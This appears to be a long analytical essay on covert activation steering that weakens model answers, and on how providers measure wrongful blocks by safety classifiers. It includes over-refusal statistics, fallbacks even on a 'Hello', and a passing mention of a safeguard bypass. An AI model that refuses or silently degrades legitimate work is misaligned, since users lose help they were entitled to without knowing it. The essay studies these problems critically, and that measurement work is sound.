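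Running the model through the SAE without steering barely changed its scores, so the clamping caused the losses. Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy could cause even larger losses than clamping the refusal feature, and it led the model to say that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

In a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, performance dropped abruptly. Raising the clamp on one refusal feature from 2.5 to 3 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by only about two percentage points but cut GSM8K accuracy from 60.7% to 7.1%. Weak steering can be nearly harmless when it is enough to change the model's behavior. Clamping two features in Phi-3 Mini to 4 reduced the success rate of one type of automated attack from 53.8% to 13.0%, while accuracy fell three points on MMLU and rose two on GSM8K. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE with finer features might allow more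 precise steering.

The last column of the table shows conditional steering, in which a text classifier decides which prompts to steer. It recovers nearly all the lost accuracy on average, but the average can hide large losses on wrongly flagged prompts. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary math questions, and steering harmed these as much as it harmed GSM8K as a whole, accuracy would fall from 82.5% to 35.6% for the people who asked them, but only to 82.0% overall, which nobody would notice.

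The MMLU score may reflect errors of this kind. It is 2.6 points below the unsteered score, even though steering was off for every question the classifier considered safe. If steering lowered accuracy on the flagged questions by the average of 33 points, the classifier would have to flag about 8% of these ordinary exam questions to cause the drop. This estimate is rough because GSM8K rose by 2.2 points in the same comparison, so part of the MMLU difference could be variation between runs.

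### Anthropic's test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported a more favorable result on a much larger model. The company steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political views, taken from the same 34-million-feature dictionary as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, steering had little effect on accuracy on MMLU or PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge. Beyond that range accuracy dropped sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. All 29 features shared this "sweet spot", which surprised the researchers.

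Steering within the range did change the model's answers. Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered the overall score on a test of social bias by about 3% without reducing accuracy on the test. The two studies are compatible, because in both, mild steering did little damage and strong steering did a lot. They differ in how much steering the goal required. Phi-3 Mini's answers mostly began to change only at clamps above 10, where its accuracy was already falling.

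Anthropic also found effects that one would not have predicted from the features' labels. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the score for age bias by 13%. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, whereas turning up a feature for immigration itself increased it by 3.9%. Researchers label a feature by the texts in which it is active, which doesn't determine what happens when someone turns it up. A provider that turns down a feature labeled "exploit development" can't tell from the label which other skills this will weaken.

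The evaluation had limits. It used only multiple-choice questions, with ten sampled answers to each, and covered 29 features out of millions. Anthropic steered the model while it read the question as well as while it answered, and listed conditional steering as future work.

### What later work has improved

Researchers have since found better ways to limit side effects, but the limits apply only to the benchmarks they choose. With a budget that allowed side effects of up to 3 points on three benchmarks, Raj found that 40 of 55 settings still changed the behavior and stayed within budget on new questions. With a 1-point budget, only 9 of 24 did. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on the target behaviors, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and doesn't come just from disturbing the model. But the settings chosen under the 3-point budget also lowered accuracy on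 GSM8K, which the budget didn't cover, by an average of 10.24 points.

Other measurements show smaller effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU and on a test of factual recall typically changed by less than 5%, although the largest changes for two combinations of model and test were 8.5 and 12.3 points. Differences in steering strength, target behavior and model could explain much of the disagreement. Published averages are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a provider's own vector.

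Attempts to get cleaner vectors have had mixed results. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) used an SAE to filter irrelevant features out of the examples before averaging them. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best version raised the success rate from 38% to 46% for one behavior but lowered it from 34% to 32% for refusal. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reproduced basic feature steering on Llama 3.1 with public SAEs but found it fragile, with results that depended on the layer, the strength and the context. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) concluded that SAEs may help reveal when a model relies on a patient's demographics, but that steering is only marginally useful for correcting this in realistic tasks.

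More progress has come from steering selectively. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for treating every input as if it needed correction. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes a method that pushes the activations of malicious prompts toward refusal and leaves those of harmless prompts largely unchanged. Such methods build the detector into the steering, and the detector can still be wrong. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports on a method that steered only tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary between honest and dishonest activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, neutral tokens also fell on that side, so the method steered them too, and the MMLU score dropped by 16 points.

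Side effects may also be predictable. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often lopsided. For example, steering one behavior could strengthen a second even though steering the second weakened the first. The similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of the pattern. A forecasting method did much better at ranking the side effects and predicting their direction before anyone applied the steering. A provider could use such forecasts to decide which capabilities to test first, but it would still have to run the tests.

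### A wrongful restriction that looks like an answer

Suppose the engineer asks for a fix to a memory bug, and the detector wrongly flags the request. A fallback or a block would be visible. With steering, the engineer may get a patch that compiles, with a confident explanation, but misses a case the unsteered model would have caught. The engineer has no better answer to compare it with. Trying again will probably set off the same detector and produce another weakened answer.

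Counting refusals can't detect this harm. Phi-3 Mini lost more than half of its accuracy on math problems without refusing any of them. Complaints will also understate the problem, since people who don't know they got a worse answer have no reason to complain. The provider can tell from its log which requests it steered, but not how much the steering harmed each user.

Even tests designed to find collateral damage can miss answers that get worse without becoming refusals. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) study steering as a repair for jailbreaks. For every jailbreak, they generate ten harmless neighbors, five with the same structure and five that reuse its alarming words. They found that a steered model could refuse many of these neighbors while its score on MMLU, a general exam, stayed nearly unchanged. The neighbors represent the people at risk much better than a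 general exam does, because a detector is most likely to be wrong about requests that resemble forbidden ones. But PatchBench counts every response to them that isn't a refusal as a success, no matter how bad the response is.

### Comparing answers with steering on and off

A test that would catch the faulty patch gives the model the same tasks twice, once with steering on and once with it off, and scores the answers without telling the grader which is which. If *s* is the score on task *i*, the average loss over *n* tasks and its 95% confidence interval are

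$$\bar D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^{\text{off}} - s_i^{\text{on}}\right), \qquad \bar D \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences. Pairing the answers removes the variation in difficulty between tasks. Blinding matters because the steered answers read well, and a grader who knew which ones they were might look harder for mistakes in them.

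For conditional steering, the tasks have to be legitimate requests that the detector flags. Almost none of the requests in a general benchmark would trigger steering, so the results would understate the loss, as in the math example above. Always-on steering needs a broad set of ordinary tasks as well.

The number of tasks also affects whether a test detects a loss. If steering spoils 15% of the tasks and, by chance, rescues 5% that the unsteered model would have failed, the true loss is 10 points. With 64 tasks, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the test could easily miss that loss. With 300 tasks, the margin is about 5 points. Raj used 64 GSM8K questions per setting, which helps explain why only 14 of 56 settings showed a clear decrease although the average loss was about 10 points.

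Raj's experiment is otherwise a good model for the procedure. Raj fixed the layer and strength before the final tests and did not adjust them afterward, which prevents anyone from picking the setting with the best results. Raj had a language model score the written answers without showing it which model or steering direction had produced them. These tests also showed that multiple-choice results aren't enough. Steering toward and away from hallucination had opposite effects on multiple-choice questions, but in free text both raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4.

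A test of harm to users would need to differ from Raj's in two ways. Raj's judge rated the behavior being steered, and nobody checked its ratings against human ones. For the engineer's patch, the score should instead depend on whether the patch closes the hole and leaves the program working. Raj also removed 12 of 288 sets of answers because at least one answer in each never ended. The test should count endless answers as failures, because they are failures to a user.

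*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses a simpler version for open-ended requests. A judge compares each steered answer with an unsteered one from the same model, and a win rate below 50% for the steered answers indicates a loss of quality. Both versions require the ability to switch the steering off, which users don't have.

### Prompts and fine-tuning as alternatives

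A provider can also weaken a model by adding hidden instructions to the prompt or by fine-tuning it. A common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights **W** alone and trains a small correction made of two thin matrices:

$$\mathbf{W}' = \mathbf{W} + \mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$$

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods for making two Gemma 2 models express a given concept. A judge gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expression of the concept, relevance to the question and fluency. The table shows four of the methods on the smaller model with English prompts.

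| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Trained steering whose strength varies by token (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The difference-of-means vector, the kind that Raj used, did worse than the prompt on every measure. Trained steering had the strongest effect but reduced relevance more. Across eleven kinds of side effect combined, Yang and colleagues found no steering method that beat the prompt on the target without doing more damage. Earlier studies had similar results. A system prompt urging Phi-3 Mini to be responsible reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks to 29.4%, slightly lower than the strongest clamp did, and lowered the model's MMLU score by less than one point, but it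 also made the model refuse more harmless requests. In limited experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found prompts about as effective and as specific as feature steering.

None of these comparisons measured how well each method weakens a chosen skill, so the ranking may not carry over. A prompt that asks for worse work is effective only if the model follows it and can lower its performance as intended, and the model might reveal the instruction to the user. LoRA requires a training run for each restricted category, but the provider can then test the weakened version as a fixed model. Steering needs only a stored vector, and the provider can adjust its strength at any time, so a test with steering on and off at one strength may not predict the results at another. All three methods can produce fluent answers that are wrong more often, and the same paired test applies to each.

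## How the rate of wrongful restrictions is estimated

Estimating how many people a provider restricts by mistake starts with deciding what counts as a mistake. The estimate is separate from measuring how much a restriction harms the people it affects, which can be done by comparing answers with steering on and off.

### What counts as a false positive

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card counts a flag as a false positive only if the classifier "is not intended to block" that use, so the false positive rate depends on what the company intends to block. Anthropic's post on Fable 5's safeguards describes these intentions for cybersecurity by sorting requests into four tiers.

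| Tier | Examples | What Anthropic intends on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, moving stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, bug bounties, working exploits, flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until it can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block "a large fraction" |
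| Benign use | Debugging, patching known flaws, analyzing logs, reverse engineering malware | Allow |

The low-risk tier is the hardest to score because the same block could be a false positive under one of Anthropic's definitions but not the other. Anthropic doesn't consider these requests very concerning, but knowingly blocks many of them as part of its safety margin. These blocks aren't false positives under the system card's definition, because Anthropic intends them. But in its post on the tiers, Anthropic says that a larger margin means more false positives, which it describes as "genuinely benign prompts being blocked".

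In biology, the two definitions give very different false positive rates. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. By the system card's definition, blocking a student's question about cell division would have been correct, although Anthropic called such blocks false positives. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to include detailed exemptions for benign uses, and retrained the classifier. The launch version made a great many errors by the new rules, far more than by its original ones. Under the narrow definition, a provider can bring its false positive rate close to zero by forbidding an entire subject.

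Comparing the rate of wrongful restrictions between versions requires a fixed definition of "wrongful." When Anthropic decided that Fable 5.1 would allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, blocking a difficult search of that kind became an error, even if the detector treated the search the same way as before.

The alternative is to count blocks on users who did nothing wrong. By that count, blocking a penetration tester with a signed contract is a false positive. So are some blocks in the prohibited tier, since Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use techniques such as evading security software. The provider's count omits innocent users whom the rule itself restricts, because it measures only how well the detector follows the rule.

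A provider has a reason to prefer the first count, because neither a detector nor a model can verify a contract. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, so a rule that trusted such claims would be easy to abuse. This supports restricting users regardless of the authorization they claim, but the contracted tester still loses access. Publishing both counts would separate the detector's mistakes from the restrictions caused by the policy itself.

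Both counts treat all errors as equal, so a fallback on a trivial question counts as much as one that ruins an overnight task. The post that defines the tiers also proposes a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks, based on what a jailbreak lets an attacker do and how easily others could use it, but Anthropic proposes no such scale for wrongful blocks.

### How rare offenses affect precision

Suppose a detector handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are prohibited. It has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. It rightly flags 950 requests and wrongly flags about 500 of the 999,000 legitimate ones, so its precision is about 66%. In general, if π is the share of requests that are prohibited, *R* is the recall and φ is the false positive rate,

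$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)\varphi}$$

If only 0.01% of requests are prohibited, the same detector correctly flags 95 and still wrongly flags about 500, so its precision falls to about 16%. A provider will therefore measure much higher precision during a wave of attacks than in a quiet month, and figures from two products with different users aren't comparable.

The definition of a false positive can matter as much as the base rate. Suppose that 1,000 of the million requests are prohibited and malicious, as in the first example, and that another 2,000 are also prohibited but come from penetration testers working under contract. The detector flags 90% of the testers' requests, as the provider wants.

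| | Provider's count | Count by the user's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 2,750 | 950 |
| Wrongly flagged | About 500 | About 2,300 |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.23% |
| Precision | 85% | 29% |

Both columns describe the same detector and the same 3,250 flags. The testers make up 0.2% of the traffic, but reclassifying them more than quadruples the false positive rate.

Somebody who knows only the flag rate *F* can still put a ceiling on the false positive rate. Wrong flags are a subset of all flags, so

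$$\varphi = \frac{F\,(1-\text{precision})}{1-\pi} \le \frac{F}{1-\pi}$$

In the first example, the flag rate is 0.145%, so an outsider who didn't know the precision could still conclude that the false positive rate was at most about 0.145%. This limit applies only to the average over the traffic measured.

### Requests, sessions and users

The rate also depends on whether the unit is a request, a session or a person. If each exchange has a 0.05% chance of being wrongly flagged and the errors are independent, a session of 40 exchanges has about a 2% chance (1 − 0.9995⁴⁰) of at least one wrong flag. The errors usually aren't independent, because successive checks read mostly the same text and people tend to return with the same kind of work.

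Dependence doesn't change the average number of wrong flags per session, which is 40 × 0.05%, or 0.02. It changes how many sessions share them:

$$\text{share of sessions affected} = \frac{0.02}{\text{average wrong flags per affected session}}$$

When wrong flags cluster in the same sessions, they affect fewer people but affect each one more often. About 2% of sessions are affected if nearly all of those sessions have a single wrong flag, and 0.2% if they average ten each.

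*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes an extreme case. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session on one account, even after inputs like "Hello". The greeting alone can hardly have caused this. The checks also cover memory and files, so background material about disease may have triggered the switch, though the report doesn't establish the cause. An average over millions of users can't show how often wrongful restrictions occur on that account.

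Counting flagged exchanges also understates how many answers come from the weaker model, because a conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges, its errors are independent, and the engineer never switches back. The chance that a flag has occurred by exchange *k* is then about *k* × 0.05%. Averaged over 40 exchanges, about 1% of answers would come from the weaker model.

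Several detectors also run at once, so a user's chance of a wrongful fallback depends on their combined false positive rate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). If each of these four categories had a false positive rate of 0.05%, up to 0.2% of legitimate requests would set off at least one.

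### Test sets of harmless requests

The simplest way to look for false positives is to write harmless requests and see which ones the system blocks. XSTest, released by Röttger and colleagues in 2023, contains 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. In 2024 Cui and colleagues automated the approach in OR-Bench by having a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still sounded alarming. OR-Bench contains 80,000 of these prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones.

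Both sets were built to measure over-refusal in models and consist of short, single questions, so they are less suited to testing a detector that reads a long coding session with files and search results. They are also public, so a provider can train on them, deliberately or not. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it" and notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game.

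More recently, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons. They tested it on hundreds of synthetic prompts because the agency couldn't share classified information and the company wouldn't share user data. It detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic took this to suggest that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

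In live use, the classifier flagged as misuse some harmless conversations about nuclear weapons, which people were discussing because of events in the Middle East. The synthetic prompts evidently hadn't covered such conversations well enough. Because these errors had a common cause, they would have occurred around the same time, and a test in a calmer month could have missed all of them.

Real conversations make a better test set, but a rate measured on one collection may not hold for another. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier classifier systems to refuse 0.1% of the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073%, almost twice the other's 0.038%.

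Providers can also detect false positives with ordinary benchmarks by running the same model with and without its safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The two models have the same weights, and paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that reacted to tasks with no cyber content.

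If the score is the percentage of tasks solved and chance variation is small, the safeguards must have changed the outcome on at least about 5% of the tasks. The share flagged could be much larger, because the fallback model would solve many of the flagged tasks anyway. The tasks are also harder and more technical than most requests, so the percentage doesn't apply to ordinary use.

### Sampling live traffic

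Live traffic contains requests that nobody thought to put in a test set, but someone has to find the relevant ones and label them. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic built one set by sampling traffic about finding vulnerabilities from its "monitoring linear probes" and had a language model grade it. This method finds rare requests efficiently, but it can distort the error rates.

In the first example, 500 of the 999,000 legitimate requests were wrongly flagged. Suppose a monitoring probe that tends to react to the same things as the detector selects 10,000 of the legitimate requests for the sample.

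| | Selected by the monitoring probe | Not selected | All legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 989,000 | 999,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 4% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The false positive rate in the sample is 4%, which is 80 times the rate for legitimate traffic as a whole. The sample also misses a fifth of the false positives, perhaps including the strangest ones, such as a flagged greeting. It overstates recall too. If the monitoring probe selects 900 of the 1,000 prohibited requests and the detector flags 890 of these, measured recall is about 99%. But the detector may catch only 60 of the other 100, in which case its real recall is 95%.

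A sampler can avoid this bias by drawing some requests at random from every range of probe scores, including the lowest. Each sampled request then gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection, so a request with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000 requests. The low-scoring groups need large samples because a single error there can shift the estimate a lot.

Anthropic's second set avoids some of these difficulties. To measure blocks on secure coding and similar work, Anthropic broadly sampled the security conversations that people had held with two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Fable's detectors hadn't influenced these conversations, whereas Fable's own users may have learned to avoid subjects that cause a fallback. However, people may give a stronger model like Fable different work, such as longer tasks.

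The filter on this second set matters more. A language model decided whether each session was "purely defensive in nature", and only the sessions that passed counted. The engineer's session might include a question about how an attacker would reach the flaw, which is sensible to ask before fixing it. A strict grader would exclude that session, although a detector is likely to flag sessions of this kind. The measured rate therefore probably applies to work that is easier to recognize as defensive.

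### Shadow runs

A shadow run logs the detector's decisions without blocking anything, so graders can read the full answer the user received and judge whether blocking it would have prevented any harm. Users also have no reason to change their behavior, so the traffic reflects normal use.

During a month-long run, the system built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have refused 0.05% of all queries. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of those refusals would have been wrong, but the average false positive rate for that traffic was at most about 0.05%. The rate could have been much higher among chemists. The month also ended on January 1, so it included a holiday period when some chemists were presumably away from work.

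A shadow run also can't show what happens once real blocking starts. Some users will rephrase the same harmless request and be flagged several times, while others will switch to another company's model. Attackers will change their methods, and the provider may then retrain the detector or lower its threshold. The provider should therefore measure the rate of wrongful restrictions again in the first weeks of blocking.

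The provider can estimate the false positive rate from logged flags. It has graders judge a random sample of the flagged requests, then multiplies the flag rate by the share of the sample that was wrongly flagged. In the first example, grading 400 of the 1,450 flags would give a precision of 66% with a margin of error of about 5 points, which would put the false positive rate between 0.043% and 0.057%. This method requires grading far fewer requests than searching legitimate traffic for an error that occurs once in 2,000 requests, but only someone with access to the flags can use it.

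Another option is to compare refusal rates with and without the detector, which requires large samples. Anthropic reported no statistically significant increase in refusals on live traffic with its first Constitutional Classifiers, but the true increase may not have been zero. If 1% of conversations end in a refusal and each group has 5,000 conversations, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 percentage points. That comparison would not detect an added rate of 0.05% and might miss one of 0.3%.

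### What users report

User reports can reveal errors that test sets don't cover. For example, Famulare reported that "Hello" caused a fallback, which few people would think to test for and a tester using a fresh account might never reproduce.

User complaints are nearly useless for estimating the rate of wrongful restrictions. The article about Famulare's report estimates that Claude has 18 to 30 million users worldwide. If a detector wrongly restricted one user in 2,000, that would be 9,000 to 15,000 people, and their complaints could fill a forum even if the detector worked well for nearly everyone. Many people also won't bother to report a fallback, and some complaints will come from people the provider meant to block.

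A provider could estimate what share of wrongful restrictions users report by comparing user reports with its own graded flags. If graders estimate 500 wrongful restrictions in a week and users reported 25 of them, the reporting rate is 5%. Applying that rate to later weeks would be risky, because people report more when a model is new or a problem is in the news.

### Who labels the requests

Every method except the raw flag rate depends on deciding which requests were legitimate. Experts are the obvious choice for specialized subjects, but they are expensive, and privacy limits what outsiders may read. Anthropic and the NNSA used synthetic prompts for this reason. A language model can grade thousands of real conversations without showing them to a person, but it may repeat the detector's mistakes.

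The risk is considerable when the grader and the detector learned from the same rules or from related models. If both treat the phrase "buffer overflow" as a sign of an attack, the grader will mark the detector's false positives as correct. Expert labels can expose the problem. As the grader in Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have labeled about one in seven of the security experts' harmless prompts as attacks.

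Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with experts. Zhang and colleagues reported 78% recall for Claude's self-assessment, which measures agreement between models. Recall was 94% for high-priority conversations, so the models agreed more often on the serious cases. Lower-priority cases matter more for estimating false positives, because harmless requests are most likely to be mislabeled there.

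A provider can correct for a grader's errors if experts check part of its work. Let *s* be the share of truly harmless flagged requests that the grader recognizes as harmless, and *t* the share of truly harmful ones that it recognizes as harmful. If the grader calls a share *g* of all flagged requests harmless, the true share is

$$q = \frac{g - (1-t)}{s + t - 1}$$

A suspicious grader might have an *s* of 60% and a *t* of 98%. In the first example, where 34.5% of the flags are wrong, this grader would mark only 22% as wrong, and the estimated false positive rate would fall from 0.05% to about 0.03%. The formula recovers the true share if the requests the experts checked are a fair sample.

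The correction assumes that experts know the right answer, but they may disagree on dual-use requests. For example, Anthropic classes reverse engineering malware as benign, while Fable's rules forbid looking for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. An analyst who takes apart a piece of malware and finds a flaw in it is doing both. The high-risk tier also includes vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, so the correct label depends on what those models can do at the time, which a grader can't tell from the conversation.

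Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Two qualified toxicologists could reasonably disagree about whether a model should help with a similar project today.

The estimate also depends on how much context the grader sees. Anthropic's nuclear classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news, and the extra context showed they were harmless when another system reviewed several flagged conversations together. A grader who saw one conversation at a time might have made the same mistake as the classifier.

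When graders disagree, reporting a range is more informative than forcing a verdict on each disputed request. Suppose two experts independently review 200 flagged requests. They agree that 120 are prohibited and 50 are legitimate, and they disagree about 30. Precision is between 60% and 75%, depending on how one counts the disputed requests. Settling all 30 by a third vote would produce a single number but hide how much it depends on judgment.

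Even perfect agreement about the text isn't enough for a count based on conduct, since the text may not reveal who the user is. Anthropic's verification programs for cybersecurity and life sciences could provide a partial solution. The provider could run Fable's detector in shadow mode on the traffic of vetted users and count nearly every flag as a restriction on someone with a legitimate purpose. Vetted professionals are among the people the current rules restrict most, though they aren't typical users.

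### How many cases a test needs

A test that finds no errors still doesn't show that the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is φ, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent legitimate cases is (1 − φ)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-\varphi)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varphi \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. To show that a rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs about 6,000 legitimate cases with no errors. A test of 300 cases can show only that the rate is below 1%.

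Anthropic's nuclear classifier produced no false positives in testing, but the test may have included too few harmless prompts to prove much. Given that result, a detection rate of 94.8% and an overall accuracy of 96.2% imply that about 27% of the prompts were harmless. Anthropic reports only that there were "hundreds" of prompts. Even if there were 900, only about 240 were harmless, and the upper bound on the false positive rate is about 1.2%. With 300 prompts, it would be nearly 4%.

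Six thousand cases is also a minimum, because a good detector can easily fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate is 0.025%, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 6,000 cases. A tester who wants to allow for a few errors needs more cases.

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 6,000 |
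| 1 | About 475 | About 9,500 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 12,600 |
| 3 | About 775 | About 15,500 |

The tester has to choose the number of cases before starting. Adding cases after each error until the result passes would make the bound look stronger than it is.

The formula also assumes independent cases, so 6,000 variations on a few templates don't qualify. For requests grouped by user, a standard correction gives the effective number of cases:

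$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of requests per user, and ρ measures how similar results are for requests from the same user, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If 300 users supply 20 requests each and ρ is 0.5, the 6,000 requests are equivalent to about 570 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.05% to about 0.5%. ρ can't be estimated from a test without errors, so the cautious choice is to count only the 300 users instead of their requests, which gives a bound of 1%.

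The bound holds only for the population the cases came from. If 1% of a random sample of 6,000 legitimate requests concern security, 60 come from people like the engineer. Even with no errors among those 60, the false positive rate for security work could be as high as 5%, a hundred times the bound for the whole sample.

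## What providers' published figures show, and who is blocked

Anthropic has published several rates for its detectors, but few of them measure the same thing. The table lists the main ones, along with test results for Google DeepMind's cyber probe for Gemini. "No labels" means the provider reported a rate for its traffic without judging which requests were legitimate.

| Figure | What it counts | Measured on | Date | Who judged what was legitimate |
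|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Refusals that the first Constitutional Classifiers added | Live traffic | 2025 | No labels |
| 0.05% | Queries that the second-generation system flagged | Live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no blocking | December 2025 | No labels |
| Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback | Early sessions with Fable 5 | June 2026 | No labels |
| 0.01% and 0.49% | Refusals by the model itself | Harmless test prompts, through the API and on claude.ai | June 2026 | Anthropic, in choosing the prompts |
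| 1% | Harmless conversations that Claude's self-assessment flags for review, without blocking them | Conversations with Fable 5 | October 2026 | A stronger classifier |
| 0.7% and 6.7% | Harmless prompts that Google DeepMind's probe flags | Ordinary short prompts, and security prompts that resemble attacks | 2026 | Google DeepMind, with security experts for the second set |

Nearly all of these figures are Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind's come from test prompts rather than live use. The figures can't show whether OpenAI or Google restricts more legitimate users than Anthropic does. A comparison would require the companies to run their detectors on the same set of legitimate requests.

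### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic describes the oldest figure, 0.38%, inconsistently. Its post on the second-generation classifiers gives it as an increase in refusals of harmless queries. In the technical paper, Cunningham and colleagues call it "a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic". The two descriptions differ because Claude also refuses some requests without any classifier. If Claude alone refused 1% of requests, an increase of 0.38 percentage points would bring the total to 1.38%.

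The 0.38% figure is better read as an increase in refusals. Anthropic tested the first classifiers by comparing refusals with and without them, which yields a difference. The paper also compares 0.38% with the new system's 0.05%, which counts only what the classifiers flag. That comparison makes sense only if the 0.38% also excludes Claude's own refusals.

Even so, an increase in refusals leaves out flags on requests that Claude would have refused anyway. Suppose the old classifiers flagged 50 of 10,000 conversations, and Claude would have refused 12 of those without them. Refusals would rise by 0.38 percentage points, but the flag rate would be 0.5%. The newer 0.05% figure is a flag rate, so it includes any such flags. Anthropic's claimed 87% drop matches a fall from 0.38 to 0.05, so it may understate how far flags fell. The two measurements also come from different models and different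 months, so some of the change could be due to differences in traffic.

Both figures are the share of live traffic flagged, and that traffic includes people who want help with weapons. Neither is therefore a false positive rate, although the post describes both as rates on "harmless queries". At 0.05%, the new system would flag 50 of every 100,000 queries. If 30 of those came from people who wanted help with weapons, the false positive rate would be about 0.02%, and if none did, it would be 0.05%.

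### Two Fable 5 figures that seem to conflict

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) reported over-refusal rates of 0.01% through the API and 0.49% on claude.ai for a set of harmless prompts. Depending on which measure they use, readers could conclude that one session in twenty goes wrong or that almost none do.

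Both figures can be true because they count different events. Suppose a student asks Fable 5 about cell division. Fable 5 would answer, but the biology classifier intervenes and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The session counts as a fallback but not as an over-refusal, because Fable 5 never declined.

The units also differ, because the over-refusal test scores single prompts and the 5% figure counts sessions. If sessions averaged 20 exchanges and each affected session had only one flagged exchange, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of exchanges. The test prompts also deal with topics in Anthropic's usage policy, and few people work on those topics all day. The gap between the API and claude.ai probably comes from claude.ai's system prompt, which contains safety instructions and may make the model more cautious.

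The fallback figure isn't a false positive rate either, because it includes correct blocks, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out. It also can't be compared with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, which counts single queries and covers only weapons. Fable's classifiers cover most of biology and chemistry, much of cybersecurity, and distillation.

The launch figure has two further limitations. Anthropic published it on June 9, the day Fable 5 came out, and called it "early data", so it presumably describes testers and early customers rather than the general public. It also left out the hidden restriction on frontier AI development, which Anthropic estimated would affect about 0.03% of queries. That restriction didn't yet cause a fallback, so a session with a secretly weakened answer would have counted as unaffected.

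### How the detectors changed from June to November

The original cyber detector was in public use for only three days. On June 12 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on July 1 with a stricter cyber classifier. Anthropic has since published the effect of each major update, usually as a percentage reduction.

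| Date | Change | Published effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
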